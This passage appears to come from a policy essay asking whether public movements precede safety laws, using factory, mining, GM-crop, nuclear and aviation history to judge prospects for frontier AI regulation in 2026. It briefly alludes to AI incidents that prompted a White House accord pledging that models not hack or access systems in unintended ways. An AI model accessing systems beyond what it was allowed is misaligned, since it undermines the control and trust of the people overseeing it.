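The incidents have so far put AI safety on the agenda and produced many bills but no binding federal rule. It is too early to conclude that they will not lead to a law. By December, just over four months had passed, half the time Congress took to act after the elixir deaths, and the new Congress had not yet met.

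### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and he thought it naive to assume that governments regulate them to protect the public. Governments can keep out new competitors or hold back substitute products, which companies can't do for themselves, and politicians supply these favours in return for votes and money. Stigler tested the idea on American truck weight limits in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

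Safety rules can have the same effect. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend 50 million dollars a year on audits. That is 0.25% of revenue for a company with annual sales of 20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of 100 million. If the law keeps out a start-up that would have cost the large company 100 million a year in profit, the large company gains 50 million a year after paying for its audits.

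In *Capitalists against Markets* (2002), Peter Swenson argued that many employers had reasons to accept or even support social insurance, which weakens the theory that strong unions forced it on them. Some American manufacturers in the 1930s already paid good wages and pensions and were losing business to competitors who did not. Compulsory insurance made those competitors bear some of the same costs. An AI developer that already tests thoroughly could want mandatory testing for the same reason, if its rivals test less thoroughly.

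Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson disputed Swenson's account in *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002). They pointed out that a company's public position may not reveal what it would choose freely. By 1935 the Depression had badly weakened American business and employers expected some law to pass, so an employer who backed a mild bill may have feared a harsher one. If this is right, business support for a law can result from public pressure as well as substitute for it. To tell which happened, one needs to know what the company wanted before the pressure began.

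### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

OpenAI's position has changed several times. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licences. He was asking for the third level of regulation when hardly anybody had protested about AI safety. *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (Axios, 2025) reports that by March 2025 leading AI companies had moved from asking for regulation to promoting the policies they needed to grow and beat China.

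On 9 September 2026 Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for mandatory national rules before the end of the year. He used Kingdon's term "policy window" in the title of his post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI wanted common testing requirements, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and compulsory incident reports. It also endorsed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

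Most of this belongs to the second level. Lehane also wrote that governments should agree on safety standards for when development should slow or stop. If binding, these standards would reach the third level, but Lehane, unlike Altman, didn't ask for a regulator that could refuse a licence. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the request included evaluation gates before release. Whether these gates would be a binding limit depends on who decides if a model has passed.

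Critics close to the White House gave Stigler's explanation, that OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs. The published request fits this rather poorly, because Lehane wanted the rules to cover only a handful of well-funded developers and to exempt start-ups and most open models. A start-up would face the costs only once it reached the frontier, though that prospect might still discourage investors. OpenAI could also gain from regulation even if the rules did not hurt its rivals. A single federal law could spare it from following different rules in each state. The company is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Lehane argued that people will not adopt AI they don't trust.

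Public pressure probably explains some of the change. In May, two months before the Hugging Face breach, Lehane told Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026) that he feared AI was becoming unpopular and that "bad politics" could crush the companies. Hacker and Pierson would expect a company to say this before it backed moderate rules. But general public distrust, local opposition to data centres and the approaching elections seem more likely to have worried him than the safety movement, whose protests were still small.

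The incidents can't explain everything either. By June 2026 OpenAI was already supporting state laws in California, New York and Illinois that require transparency about catastrophic risks. Lehane attributed the later endorsements to a recent jump in what AI systems could do. That may be true, but OpenAI had also just suffered the worst publicity in its history, and the effects of the two are hard to separate.

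### The White House accord

Three weeks after Lehane's post, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for all of it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint the auditor or specify how to test a model.

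The incidents almost certainly influenced the accord's text. The companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and it would have been odd for a president to announce such a promise a year earlier. But a disaster again did not determine the strength of the remedy. The accord belongs to the first level, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

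The accord also suits the companies. They can show customers and investors that they have outside auditors while choosing those auditors themselves, and Congress may feel less need to act. Stigler's theory does not explain the accord particularly well, since it neither keeps out competitors nor raises their costs. A simpler explanation is that the companies faced public anger and a president who opposed binding rules, and agreed to what both sides could accept.

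The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that, under the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. The Congress that meets in January 2027 could propose such a law, with auditors the companies do not choose and fines for companies that fail an audit. How hard the six signatories lobby against the bill would be much better evidence of what they want than their signatures are.

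## Workplace safety laws: did workers' movements come first?

The idea that governments protect people only after those people organise should be easiest to confirm in workplace safety. People in a mill or a mine meet every day, can often see who is getting hurt, and can stop production together. Power resources theory would predict the strongest laws where workers were best organised. Britain in the 1830s, New York around 1910 and the American coalfields in 1969 all had large workers' movements, so the order of events and who decided what each law contained matter more than whether a movement existed.

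### Britain: the ten-hour campaign and the Factory Acts

Sir Robert Peel, a mill owner and member of Parliament, promoted Britain's first factory law, an 1802 act to protect apprentices in textile mills. Local magistrates were supposed to appoint visitors to check the mills. According to the University of Oxford's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, the magistrates gradually stopped doing so, and more and more owners failed to register. Peel also promoted a second act in 1819. In *The Ten Hour Movement and the 1833 Factory Act*, richardjohnbr (2011) notes that Lancashire cotton spinners gave him considerable support, but that early laws depended largely on benevolent individuals. The 1802 act counts against the strict claim because nothing like a mass campaign preceded it, though the durability claim would predict its poor enforcement.

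The mass campaign began after 1830, when Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire land agent, publicly compared child labour in the mills to slavery. Workers and their supporters formed Short Time Committees to demand a ten-hour day. Spartacus Educational's *Short Time Committees* reports 26 committees by early 1833, nearly all in Yorkshire and Lancashire. The Peel Web, a site on nineteenth-century British history, describes a mass march to York at Easter 1832 and a huge rally on Wibsey Moor in July 1833. Oastler paid much of the campaign's central costs himself and later went to prison for debt.

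The Short Time Committees also had allies in Parliament. Michael Sadler, a Tory, chaired an inquiry that interviewed 48 people who had worked in textile factories as children, and its report shocked the public. The committees chose witnesses for the inquiry. Nardinelli's *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) cites evidence that organisers coached them beforehand, so the report may have exaggerated how common the worst abuses were.

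Organised pressure therefore came before the Factory Act of August 1833, but the campaigners did not get the law they wanted. The government set up a royal commission to investigate again. The Peel Web reports that manufacturers were strongly represented on it and that it heard testimony in private, which led workers in Leeds to refuse to cooperate. The resulting Act banned most textile mills from employing children under nine. Children aged 9 to 13 could work no more than 48 hours a week and had to receive two hours of schooling a day. Older workers under 18 could work no more than twelve hours a day. The Act also banned night work for both groups.

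The campaigners had wanted to limit everyone under 18 to ten hours a day. Adult spinners could not work without young assistants, so this would have shortened the adults' day too. Under the Act, an employer could hire two sets of children, work each for eight hours, and keep the adults for as long as before. The Act was more effective than its predecessors because it created a paid inspectorate, an idea The Peel Web traces to manufacturers.

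### Whether large mill owners wanted the 1833 Act

The economist Howard Marvel proposed in *Factory Regulation* (1977) that leading manufacturers intended the Act to hurt their competitors. Jane Takes On History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) summarises his argument. Large mills mostly ran on steam. Smaller mills often ran on river water, lost working days to drought and flood, and made up the time by working long hours afterwards. They also employed more children. A limit on children's hours would therefore raise their costs most, reduce their output and push up the price of cloth, which would benefit the steam mills. The parliamentary reform of 1832 had just brought more textile manufacturers into the House of Commons.

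Marvel's description of the two kinds of mill seems sound. On Nardinelli's lowest estimate, children made up about 21% of the workforce in water-powered mills in 1835 and 14% in steam-powered ones. Inspectors began enforcing the Act only after that year's factory census, so this difference existed before the law had any effect. Marvel also found that courts penalised small mills disproportionately once enforcement began.

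His evidence about motives is much weaker. He was unsure whether the penalties reflected the political influence of large mills or more frequent offences by small ones. A manufacturer can also gain from a law he never asked for. And if the large owners simply wanted to hurt their competitors, as Stigler's theory of regulation would suggest, it is hard to see why they waited until thousands were marching for something stricter. It seems more likely that the Short Time Committees made some kind of law hard to avoid, and large manufacturers then helped choose a version they could afford.

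Some writers have suspected the workers of self-interest instead. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior claimed that spinners had invented stories of cruelty to children because they knew Parliament would not legislate for adults. Polanyi, by contrast, thought that landowners led the resistance to the mill owners and that working people were "hardly a factor".

*Senior vs. Polanyi on the Motivations Behind the 1833 Factory Act* (Özgür, 2012) compares these views with four books about factories published between 1835 and 1845. Andrew Ure and William Cooke Taylor, who defended child labour, blamed the spinners and their unions for the Act. Peter Gaskell and Friedrich Engels attributed it to the terrible conditions. This is some evidence that contemporaries took the workers' pressure seriously, but Ure and Taylor had a reason to exaggerate it, because a law seems less worthy if unions pushed for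 it to raise wages.

### The first inspectors and the ten-hour limit

The government appointed four inspectors for about 4,000 mills, and the UK Parliament acknowledges that owners widely evaded the law. The Act still seems to have had some effect. Taylor complained that the number of children aged 9 to 13 in Manchester's factories had fallen from 21,977 in May 1835 to 10,627 in February 1839. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, since Nardinelli found that rising incomes and new machinery were already reducing child labour.

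The inspectors did much to sustain the law. In *Leonard Horner*, a study of the man who oversaw the Lancashire mills from 1833 to 1859, Martin credits the first inspectors with making the Act work and laying the foundation for its extension to other industries. This resembles Heclo's account of civil servants who kept improving policy between crises. It is also evidence against a strong form of the durability claim, because salaried officials did much of what the claim attributes to organised citizens.

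The workers had to campaign for another 14 years to get the ten-hour limit. An act of 1847 restricted women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day, or 58 a week, from May 1848. By then, according to The Peel Web, the movement's supporters included Tories and Liberals, Anglican clergy, many bishops and several manufacturers. Many landowners were also angry with the manufacturers over the repeal in 1846 of the Corn Laws, which had protected British grain from cheap imports. Polanyi's explanation therefore fits 1847 better than 1833.

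Some employers evaded the new limit by having people work in relays, which kept the mills running longer and made it almost impossible to check anyone's hours. Parliament ended the relays in 1850 but in exchange raised the limit to 60 hours a week.

### New York: the 1909 strike and the Triangle fire

About 20,000 New York shirtwaist makers, most of them young immigrant women, went on strike in November 1909. They mainly wanted higher pay, shorter hours and recognition of their union. Many firms had settled by the time the strike ended in February 1910, but the Triangle Waist Company, where one of the first disputes began, still refused to recognise the union. The strike did not lead to a new factory safety code, and more than a year passed before the state seriously considered one.

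On 25 March 1911, a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 workers. The U.S. Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission* reports that people on the ninth floor found exits illegally locked and doors blocked by machinery. The fire department's ladders reached only the seventh floor. About forty young women jumped or fell to their deaths. On 5 April, more than 100,000 people joined a procession up Fifth Avenue, and another 400,000 watched.

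Middle-class reformers were the first to respond to this grief by demanding legislation. Civic and religious leaders, teachers and others met at the Metropolitan Opera House, and their meeting led to the creation of a Committee on Safety. Its members lobbied the state legislature together with other groups, including the Women's Trade Union League, an alliance of working women and wealthier supporters. Two Democratic leaders, Robert Wagner and Al Smith, introduced the bills that created the Factory Investigating Commission on 30 June. Both men belonged to Tammany Hall, the party organisation that depended on the votes of working-class immigrants. The women who had gone on strike could not vote in New York until 1917, but their fathers and brothers could.

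Unions were well represented on the commission. Wagner chaired it, Smith was his deputy, and the members included Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor. George Price, who directed its health investigations, had been inspecting workshops for a board that garment unions and employers set up after another strike in 1910. Frances Perkins, a social reformer and later the national labour secretary, took the commissioners on factory visits.

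The fire also gave the commission a chance to act on industrial disease, a danger that was much harder to see. The commission's lawyer, Abram Elkus, said at the first hearing that poor sanitation and industrial disease were "by far the most important" problems before it. In 1911 and 1912 the commission heard 472 witnesses and its staff investigated 3,385 workplaces. Only 41 of the 359 chemical plants they visited had fans to remove poisonous gases and dust. Acute poisoning was fairly rare in these plants, but many workers developed chronic illness after long exposure.

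Between 1912 and 1914 the legislature passed 13 of the 17 bills the commission submitted. The new laws required better fire precautions, ventilation, sanitation and machine guards. One of the first, listed in Mission US's *Results of the New York State Factory Investigating Commission, 1915* (2020), required factories to register, so inspectors knew where they were. Employers predicted disaster, and the Cry Wolf Project's *Triangle Fire* quotes a bakers' representative who believed that nearly every cellar bakery in the city would close within five years.

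### How New York's laws survived

The laws lost an important supporter in 1913, when the legislature impeached and removed Governor William Sulzer. His removal weakened the Democrats. Employers denounced the new rules as costly and impractical. Their allies introduced bills to exempt some factories by changing the legal definition of a factory, and to move enforcement from the state to local authorities. A coalition of the commission's supporters held a public meeting against these bills on 26 March 1915. The legislature passed many of them anyway, but the governor at the time vetoed all except one.

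This is better evidence for the durability claim than the survival of Britain's Online Safety Act, because the defenders were organised and repeal was a real danger. But a veto is one person's decision, and the Department of Labor cites no record showing that the meeting changed the governor's mind.

A comparison with coal mining also suggests that the Triangle fire was not enough by itself. According to MacLaury's *The Job Safety Law of 1970*, an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed 362 miners in December 1907. Another in Pennsylvania killed 239 less than two weeks later. Congress responded in 1910 by creating a Bureau of Mines, which could research and promote safety but had no power to inspect mines until 1941. The Triangle fire killed fewer people but led to much stronger rules. The garment workers' recent organisation may be one reason. But the fire also happened in the middle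 of the country's largest city, and a state legislature could regulate factories more easily than Congress could regulate mines at the time.

### The black lung strike and the Coal Act of 1969

An explosion at a mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men in November 1968. It was clearly a focusing event, but miners were also dying more slowly from black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. Machines introduced after the Second World War produced more of this dust. *Black Lung Revolt in West Virginia*, a 1969 magazine report, says that one in ten working miners and one in five former miners in Appalachia had signs of the disease on X-rays.

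Miners already had a union, but it had done little about black lung. From 1942 to 1968, they asked the United Mine Workers of America to get black lung recognised as a disease, and officials ignored them, according to the online encyclopedia e-WV. Tony Boyle, the union's president, agreed only in 1968 to support recognition at the state level. He then defended the mining company after the Farmington explosion, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *Against UMWA Wishes, Raleigh Co. Miners Protest to Have Black Lung Recognized*.

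Miners therefore formed their own Black Lung Association with help from doctors and activists. According to Lawyers, Guns and Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2013), the association's leaders included young men who had returned from Vietnam or had seen civil rights protests in Midwestern cities. The association wanted West Virginia to compensate miners disabled by black lung.

On 18 February 1969, 282 miners in Raleigh County walked out against the union's wishes, and the strike spread through the southern part of the state within days. On 26 February, 2,000 protesters at the state capitol heard the governor promise a new bill for a special session. They ignored the offer and went inside to lobby. When a committee of the lower house produced a weak bill, the rest of the state's miners stopped work, bringing the number on strike to more than 40,000, according to e-WV. Both houses then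 passed a stronger bill.

This is perhaps the clearest case of organised pressure changing a law. The weak bill, the larger strike and the stronger bill came in that order within a few weeks. Little else explains why the legislature changed its mind, since the explosion had happened three months earlier and the strikers were demanding compensation for a different hazard.

Congress passed the Coal Mine Health and Safety Act that December. It set strict limits on the dust miners could breathe, required regular federal inspections and provided payments for miners disabled by black lung. MacLaury attributes the law to the Farmington explosion, which may well explain why Congress acted in 1969. But the explosion does not explain the dust limits or the black lung payments, which addressed problems the strike had made national issues rather than the way the Farmington miners died.

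The miners' union was large and legally independent of the employers, yet it obstructed members who wanted a safety law. Joseph Yablonski, who criticised the leadership on safety, ran against Boyle for the union presidency in 1969. Gunmen murdered him, his wife and his daughter the day after President Nixon signed the Act, and a court later convicted Boyle of ordering the killings. The number of unions or union members would have been a poor guide to which side the union's leaders would take.

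### The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970

A year later Congress extended federal protection to most other workplaces, which employed more than 55 million people. Historians disagree about where this law came from. MacLaury, the Labor Department's historian, gives most of the credit to officials. In 1965 the Public Health Service called for a major national programme on occupational health, and in May 1966 President Johnson told reporters it was time to act. Two departments then quarrelled over which should run the programme. In 1967 the public learned that lung cancer had killed almost a hundred uranium miners since the 1940s. Labor secretary Willard Wirtz responded by imposing a radiation limit without hearings. This strengthened his department's position, and in January 1968 Johnson sent Congress a bill based on its proposals. In *Tragedy in the Uranium Mines* (1998), MacLaury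 credits the "progressive outlook" of the Johnson administration.

*The Origins of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970* (Donnelly, 1982) instead traces the law to ordinary workers who went on strike without their union leaders' approval. In 1965, a Philadelphia firm fired four truck drivers who refused work they thought dangerous. Twelve thousand drivers struck for a week, although their union's president called the strike illegal. That summer, more than 17,000 coal miners struck over five similar dismissals. Polls showed President Johnson losing the 1968 election, and Donnelly argues that he badly needed these workers' votes.

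Donnelly makes a good case against some other explanations. Accident rates had been falling slightly, and newspapers and polls show little public interest in workplace safety before the bill appeared. Union leaders didn't push very hard either. In 1964 the main union federation, the AFL-CIO, gave politicians a 24-page list of demands with eleven sentences about safety on page 22.

It is harder to show that the strikes caused the bill. Safety disputes never made up more than 1.6% of American strikes in any year of the 1960s. Donnelly uses this figure to show that unions neglected safety, but it also suggests that the strikes he cites were exceptional. His best evidence about the government's fears is the Democratic Party chairman's warning in August 1967 that the party was losing ordinary workers. But the chairman was worried about their votes in general, and Donnelly does not quote him on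 safety. Until someone finds a record linking the strikes to the bill, MacLaury's account seems somewhat stronger, although Johnson's bill probably had an electoral motive too.

### How business and unions bargained over the 1970 law

Johnson's bill would have let the labor secretary set safety standards and send inspectors into workplaces without notice. Unions supported it, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, and the bill never came to a vote. In August 1969, Nixon proposed a milder version that put a five-person board in charge instead of the Labor Department and penalized only wilful and flagrant violations. The Chamber supported this version, MacLaury thinks, because it had accepted that some law was inevitable. That would make its support reluctant, like the business support from the 1930s that Hacker and Pierson describe.

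Unions fought Nixon's board and nearly lost. His version fell only two votes short in the Senate. Senator Jacob Javits, a Republican, then offered a compromise in which the labour secretary would set and enforce standards while a separate commission heard appeals. The House passed a bill backed by the administration, but the members who negotiated the final text were mostly sympathetic to labour and chose the Senate version. They gave up an important provision that would have let the secretary shut a plant where there was imminent danger. Nixon signed the Act on 29 December 1970.

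Whatever prompted Johnson's bill, unions and their allies probably made the final law stronger. The law also made unions more active on safety, so at least some of their organising came after it. Donnelly reports that only 5% of major union contracts sampled in 1963–64 provided for unions and management to cooperate on safety, compared with 44% in a larger sample from 1974–75.

### Whether unions improve enforcement

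Comparing workplaces with and without unions can be misleading, because workers in dangerous jobs may be more likely to form unions. Sojourner and Yang, in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, avoided this problem by studying close elections. Suppose 51 of 100 workers vote for a union at one factory and 49 of 100 at another. The factories were probably very similar before the vote, but only the first gets a union. If inspectors visit it more often over the next few years, the union is a likely cause.

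Sojourner and Yang applied this method to American union elections and federal inspection records since 1985. Workplaces where the union narrowly won had more inspections, and a worker representative was present at a larger share of them. Inspectors there also found more violations and imposed higher penalties. This is strong evidence that unions help enforce an existing law. It is less clear whether enforcement saved lives. In an earlier version, *Effects of Unionization on Workplace Safety* (2014), Sojourner could not tell whether the effect on deaths was small or the data were too noisy to reveal it.

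Coal mines provide more direct evidence about injuries. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, found that union mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries between 1993 and 2010 than comparable non-union mines, and fewer deaths. Union mines reported more minor injuries, probably because non-union mines left more of them unreported. But earlier studies found no safety benefit from unions in the 1970s and 1980s, so unions do not seem to improve safety automatically. The union and non-union mines Morantz compared may also have differed in ways she could not measure.

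### Answers to the five questions

| Question | British Factory Acts, 1833 and 1847 | New York laws, 1912–1914 | Coal Act, 1969 | Occupational Safety and Health Act, 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the harm visible? | Yes in mill towns, and elsewhere after Sadler's inquiry | Fire risk yes, industrial disease much less so | Yes, though black lung developed slowly | Accidents yes, many chemical hazards no |
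| Did mass organisation come first? | Yes | Yes, but the strike was mainly about pay, hours and recognition | Yes, against the union leadership's wishes | Disputed |
| Was there a disaster? | No | Yes, 146 deaths | Yes, 78 deaths | No single one, though uranium miners' deaths helped |
| Did part of the industry want the rule? | Some manufacturers did, and large steam mills may have gained | Little sign of it | Little sign of it | Only a weaker version, once a law seemed inevitable |
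| Did the rule last? | Yes, after early evasion | Yes, after an attempt to weaken it in 1915 | Yes, and Congress strengthened it in 1977 | Yes, though court rulings limited inspections and new standards |

Workers' movements started the campaigns for a ten-hour day and for dust limits in coal mines. A fire prompted the New York laws, and officials probably initiated those of 1970, but organised groups helped to shape both. The evidence that unions helped with enforcement is strongest in the United States, whereas in Britain the early inspectors seem to have mattered more.

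Even in workplace safety, the strict claim does not hold as a general rule. Peel's act of 1802 is one counterexample, and MacLaury describes another, an American law against white phosphorus, which gave match workers a disfiguring disease of the jaw. A government study publicised the disease in 1910. Two years later Congress imposed a tax high enough to drive white phosphorus matches off the market, and the Diamond Match Company agreed to release its patent on a safer substitute. MacLaury mentions no mass movement. But a substitute already existed, which made the law far cheaper for industry than a shorter working day or dust control in every mine.

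## Technology safety rules: cases with and without a movement

Phosphorus matches had visible victims and a safe substitute, whereas the worst harms that critics of frontier AI fear have not happened and nobody has a safe substitute ready. Some other technologies resemble frontier AI more closely in these respects than mills and mines do. Large movements fought genetically modified crops and nuclear power, while aircraft, cars, gene splicing and ozone-damaging chemicals were restricted with much less public organisation.

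### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have altered in a laboratory, for example to help the plants survive weedkiller. Companies began selling them in the 1990s. Opponents could never point to a confirmed victim, and most scientists in the field consider the approved crops as safe to eat as ordinary ones. A movement against GM crops therefore had to recruit people to oppose a harm that was uncertain and technical.

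The European Community introduced its first rules on GM crops before mass opposition to them began. In 1990 it began to require official approval before anyone released a GM crop. Green parties and small campaign groups had raised safety questions during the 1980s, but most of the public still knew little about the technology.

Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece. In March 1996 British ministers admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. GM soya reached European ports later that year, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Neither the disease nor the cloning involved GM crops, but press coverage of GM food grew and became more hostile.

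Friends of the Earth and other groups leafleted supermarkets. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other large chains had done the same by spring 1999. Activists also destroyed trial crops, often in secret, to make research more expensive. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Street protests were small, but about 1.2 million Austrians, a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM technology in 1997.

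National governments voted on each approval, and they could suspend an approved crop at home if they claimed it was dangerous. Several did so in 1997. In June 1999 five governments declared they would block new approvals, and the European Union (EU) approved no new GM crops for several years. Companies that faced different rules in each country then had a reason to support stricter common ones. By 2018 European farmers were growing GM crops on only about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

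This supports the contribution claim. Officials had set up an approval system without a mass movement, and campaigners then helped turn it into a near-total halt. But the halt applied to a technology most experts considered safe, so a movement's success is weak evidence that its target is dangerous.

### Why American campaigners achieved less

American regulators decided in 1992 to treat GM foods much like other foods, and let companies choose whether to consult them before selling a new GM food. By the time European supermarkets turned against GM foods, about half of American soybeans were already GM. American campaigners also had fewer places to apply pressure, because federal agencies made the decisions and no state could block an approval for the whole country.

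In September 2000 campaign groups found traces of StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Manufacturers recalled hundreds of products, but Congress still passed no new safety law. Vermont later required labels on GM food, but in 2016, weeks after Vermont's law took effect, Congress replaced it with a milder national one.

The American movement had some success with companies. In 2001 Monsanto stopped selling a GM potato after McDonald's and other buyers turned away from it. In 2004 it shelved GM wheat, partly because farmers feared losing customers abroad. These decisions kept two products off the market but created no rule that other companies had to follow.

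### Harrison's study of what GM protests mean for AI

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) estimated how much protest helped restrain several technologies, spending only a few hours on each. A longer companion study of GM crops drew on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians, plus about ten hours on social movements to work out the lessons for AI. Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, is fairly confident about the GM history but less confident about the lessons.

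Harrison estimates that protests raised the chance of Europe's halt in GM approvals by 30 to 50 percentage points. This is an informed guess, since nobody has found a natural experiment like the rainfall that economists used to study the Tea Party protests.

The companion study found several reasons for optimism. The public already worried about AI, small protests had attracted a lot of media attention, and European GM campaigners had beaten a rich industry. The biggest obstacle was that AI protesters had no allies in government who wanted a pause, whereas the GM campaigners had Green ministers. The study concluded that protesters would struggle to win even a temporary, US-only pause within about five years.

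Two of these judgements are now dated, and the changes favour opposite sides. According to the study, biotechnology companies had probably spent more on lobbying than AI companies were spending in 2023. Its evidence included more than $140 million of American biotech lobbying between 1998 and 2003. Leading the Future, the pro-industry campaign fund, now claims to have raised about as much alone. But a pause now has political allies, since Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have introduced bills for one. They still have far less power over the outcome than a minister who can vote against an approval.

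A consumer campaign is also unlikely to stop AI development, according to the study. Shoppers could avoid GM food and lose almost nothing, because its benefits went mainly to farmers and seed companies. AI is useful to the people who would have to boycott it, it is built into many other products, and its developers were already losing money in 2023. Developers that need customers' trust may be easier to influence now, but probably on particular safety practices rather than on whether to build the next model.

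GM crops also had little military or diplomatic importance, and each European government could restrict them without a treaty. The study therefore offers little evidence about an international ban, or about how a state acts when it believes its rival will overtake it. Nuclear power is a harder test, because governments badly wanted it.

### Anti-nuclear movements in four democracies

From the early 1970s, people in many rich countries protested against nuclear power stations. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, Kitschelt (1986) compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany to explain why similar movements had different effects. He asked how easily outsiders could influence a government's decision and how well the government could carry it out.

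Sweden was open to outside influence and good at carrying out decisions. Its parties took up the issue of nuclear power, and after a 1980 referendum parliament limited the programme to twelve reactors and promised to close them by 2010. The United States was also open, but authority was split among federal agencies, states and private utilities. Opponents could seldom get a project banned, though they could delay it through hearings and lawsuits.

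Kitschelt regarded both France and West Germany as fairly closed, because outsiders had little influence on the original decisions. But the French government could push its nuclear programme through, while West German courts and state governments could delay one. According to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, protest was as widespread in France as in the countries where opponents delayed nuclear expansion. At least 40,000 people marched on the fast-breeder reactor site at Malville in July 1977. The march ended in violence, the movement never fully recovered, and the government didn't change its policy. *Peoples' movements and protests*, a history of popular movements, partly blames the organisers, who let each participant decide whether to use violence and lost local support.

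A rival explanation is that France needed nuclear power more because it lacked a strong energy industry. Kitschelt replied that West Germany and Sweden also had fairly weak energy industries, but both retreated from an all-out commitment to nuclear power.

### Testing the theory in 18 countries

Four countries are too few to separate one cause from another. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* compared 18 democracies up to the Chernobyl accident of 1986. For each country, he calculated the share of intended reactors that never operated or had to close. A country that intended to have 20 reactors and ended up with 12 would score 40%.

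He found no significant link between a movement's strength and this score. France, West Germany, Switzerland and the United States had some of the strongest movements, but their results were moderate at best. Movements did better where the public was hostile to nuclear power, and better still where politicians disagreed about it. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, which also compares countries in Western Europe, argues that neither public opposition nor sizeable protest is enough to change policy.

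The openness that Kitschelt emphasised made no significant difference across all 18 countries. It did so only when Kolb excluded Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where movements had prevented the first reactor from being built. He thinks sunk costs explain this. A government that has built nothing can drop its plans cheaply, but one that has already spent heavily will usually press on, and opponents then need courts or local authorities that can obstruct it.

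West German courts had broader grounds for reviewing nuclear plants than French courts did. A 1976 law required plants to take every precaution allowed by science and technology, so judges could examine whether a design was safe enough. French judges mostly considered whether officials had followed the correct procedure. German courts permanently stopped only one plant, but their temporary orders caused long delays. Kolb cites an estimate that delays and changing safety requirements raised the cost of German nuclear electricity from 6.1 to 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour. Demand for electricity was also growing more slowly than forecast, and a utility still waiting for a permit can cancel a reactor it no longer needs.

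The comparison has weaknesses. The four countries without reactors were also small, with hostile publics and divided politicians, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered. The score counts every cancelled reactor as a possible effect of protest, although some would have been cancelled for economic reasons alone. Kolb also counts West Germany among the most open states, whereas Kitschelt thought outsiders had little influence there, which suggests openness is hard to measure.

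If the result is right, campaigners against frontier AI are more like those in West Germany than those in Denmark. Developers and governments have already invested heavily, so a right to challenge a model's safety in court might achieve more than another large march. Disagreement among leading politicians would also help, though a movement can only partly create it.

Later events give some support to the durability claim. Sweden's parliament abandoned its phase-out in 2010, after the Centre Party, once the leading opponent of nuclear power, dropped its opposition. Germany's government extended the lives of its reactors the same year despite large protests, but reversed course after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The last German reactors closed in 2023. Harrison estimates that protest added 10 to 30 percentage points to the chance of the German phase-out. The accident probably mattered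 more, but a party and a movement that had opposed nuclear power for decades were there to use it.

### Air safety: an industry that asked for rules

American aviation had almost the opposite history. In the early 1920s no federal law stopped an untrained pilot from buying an old military plane and selling rides in it. Crashes frightened away passengers, insurers and investors. Aviation companies wanted federal safety rules, and commerce secretary Herbert Hoover said theirs was the only industry that wanted the government to regulate it.

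In May 1926 Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which gave the Commerce Department power to license pilots, certify aircraft and make traffic rules. These were binding limits, the third level of regulation, and no mass movement had demanded them. A navy airship had crashed the previous September, killing 14 people, and the dispute that followed led President Coolidge to appoint a board on aviation policy. The accident may have sped up the law's passage, but companies and lawyers had been asking for a law for years.

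The Act also made the government responsible for airways and navigation lights, which a small industry could hardly have paid for on its own. This made regulation much more attractive to the companies than a law that only imposed costs.

Putting one department in charge of both promoting and policing aviation created a risk of regulatory capture. Congress moved the work to a new agency in 1938, after a series of airline crashes, one of which killed a senator. But it kept the licences and certificates, and later made the system stricter. Federal air safety rules have lasted a century without a mass movement to defend them, which counts against the claim that safety rules need a movement to last.

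AI companies share one of these motives, since they also need customers' trust. But aviation companies could hardly attract passengers until flying became safer, whereas AI companies already have hundreds of millions of users. People in aviation also had a stronger reason to be careful, because a careless pilot usually died with the passengers and everybody knew whose plane had crashed. An AI developer, by contrast, may profit from a system for years before anyone discovers the harm it has done.

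### Car safety: one campaigner and a scandal

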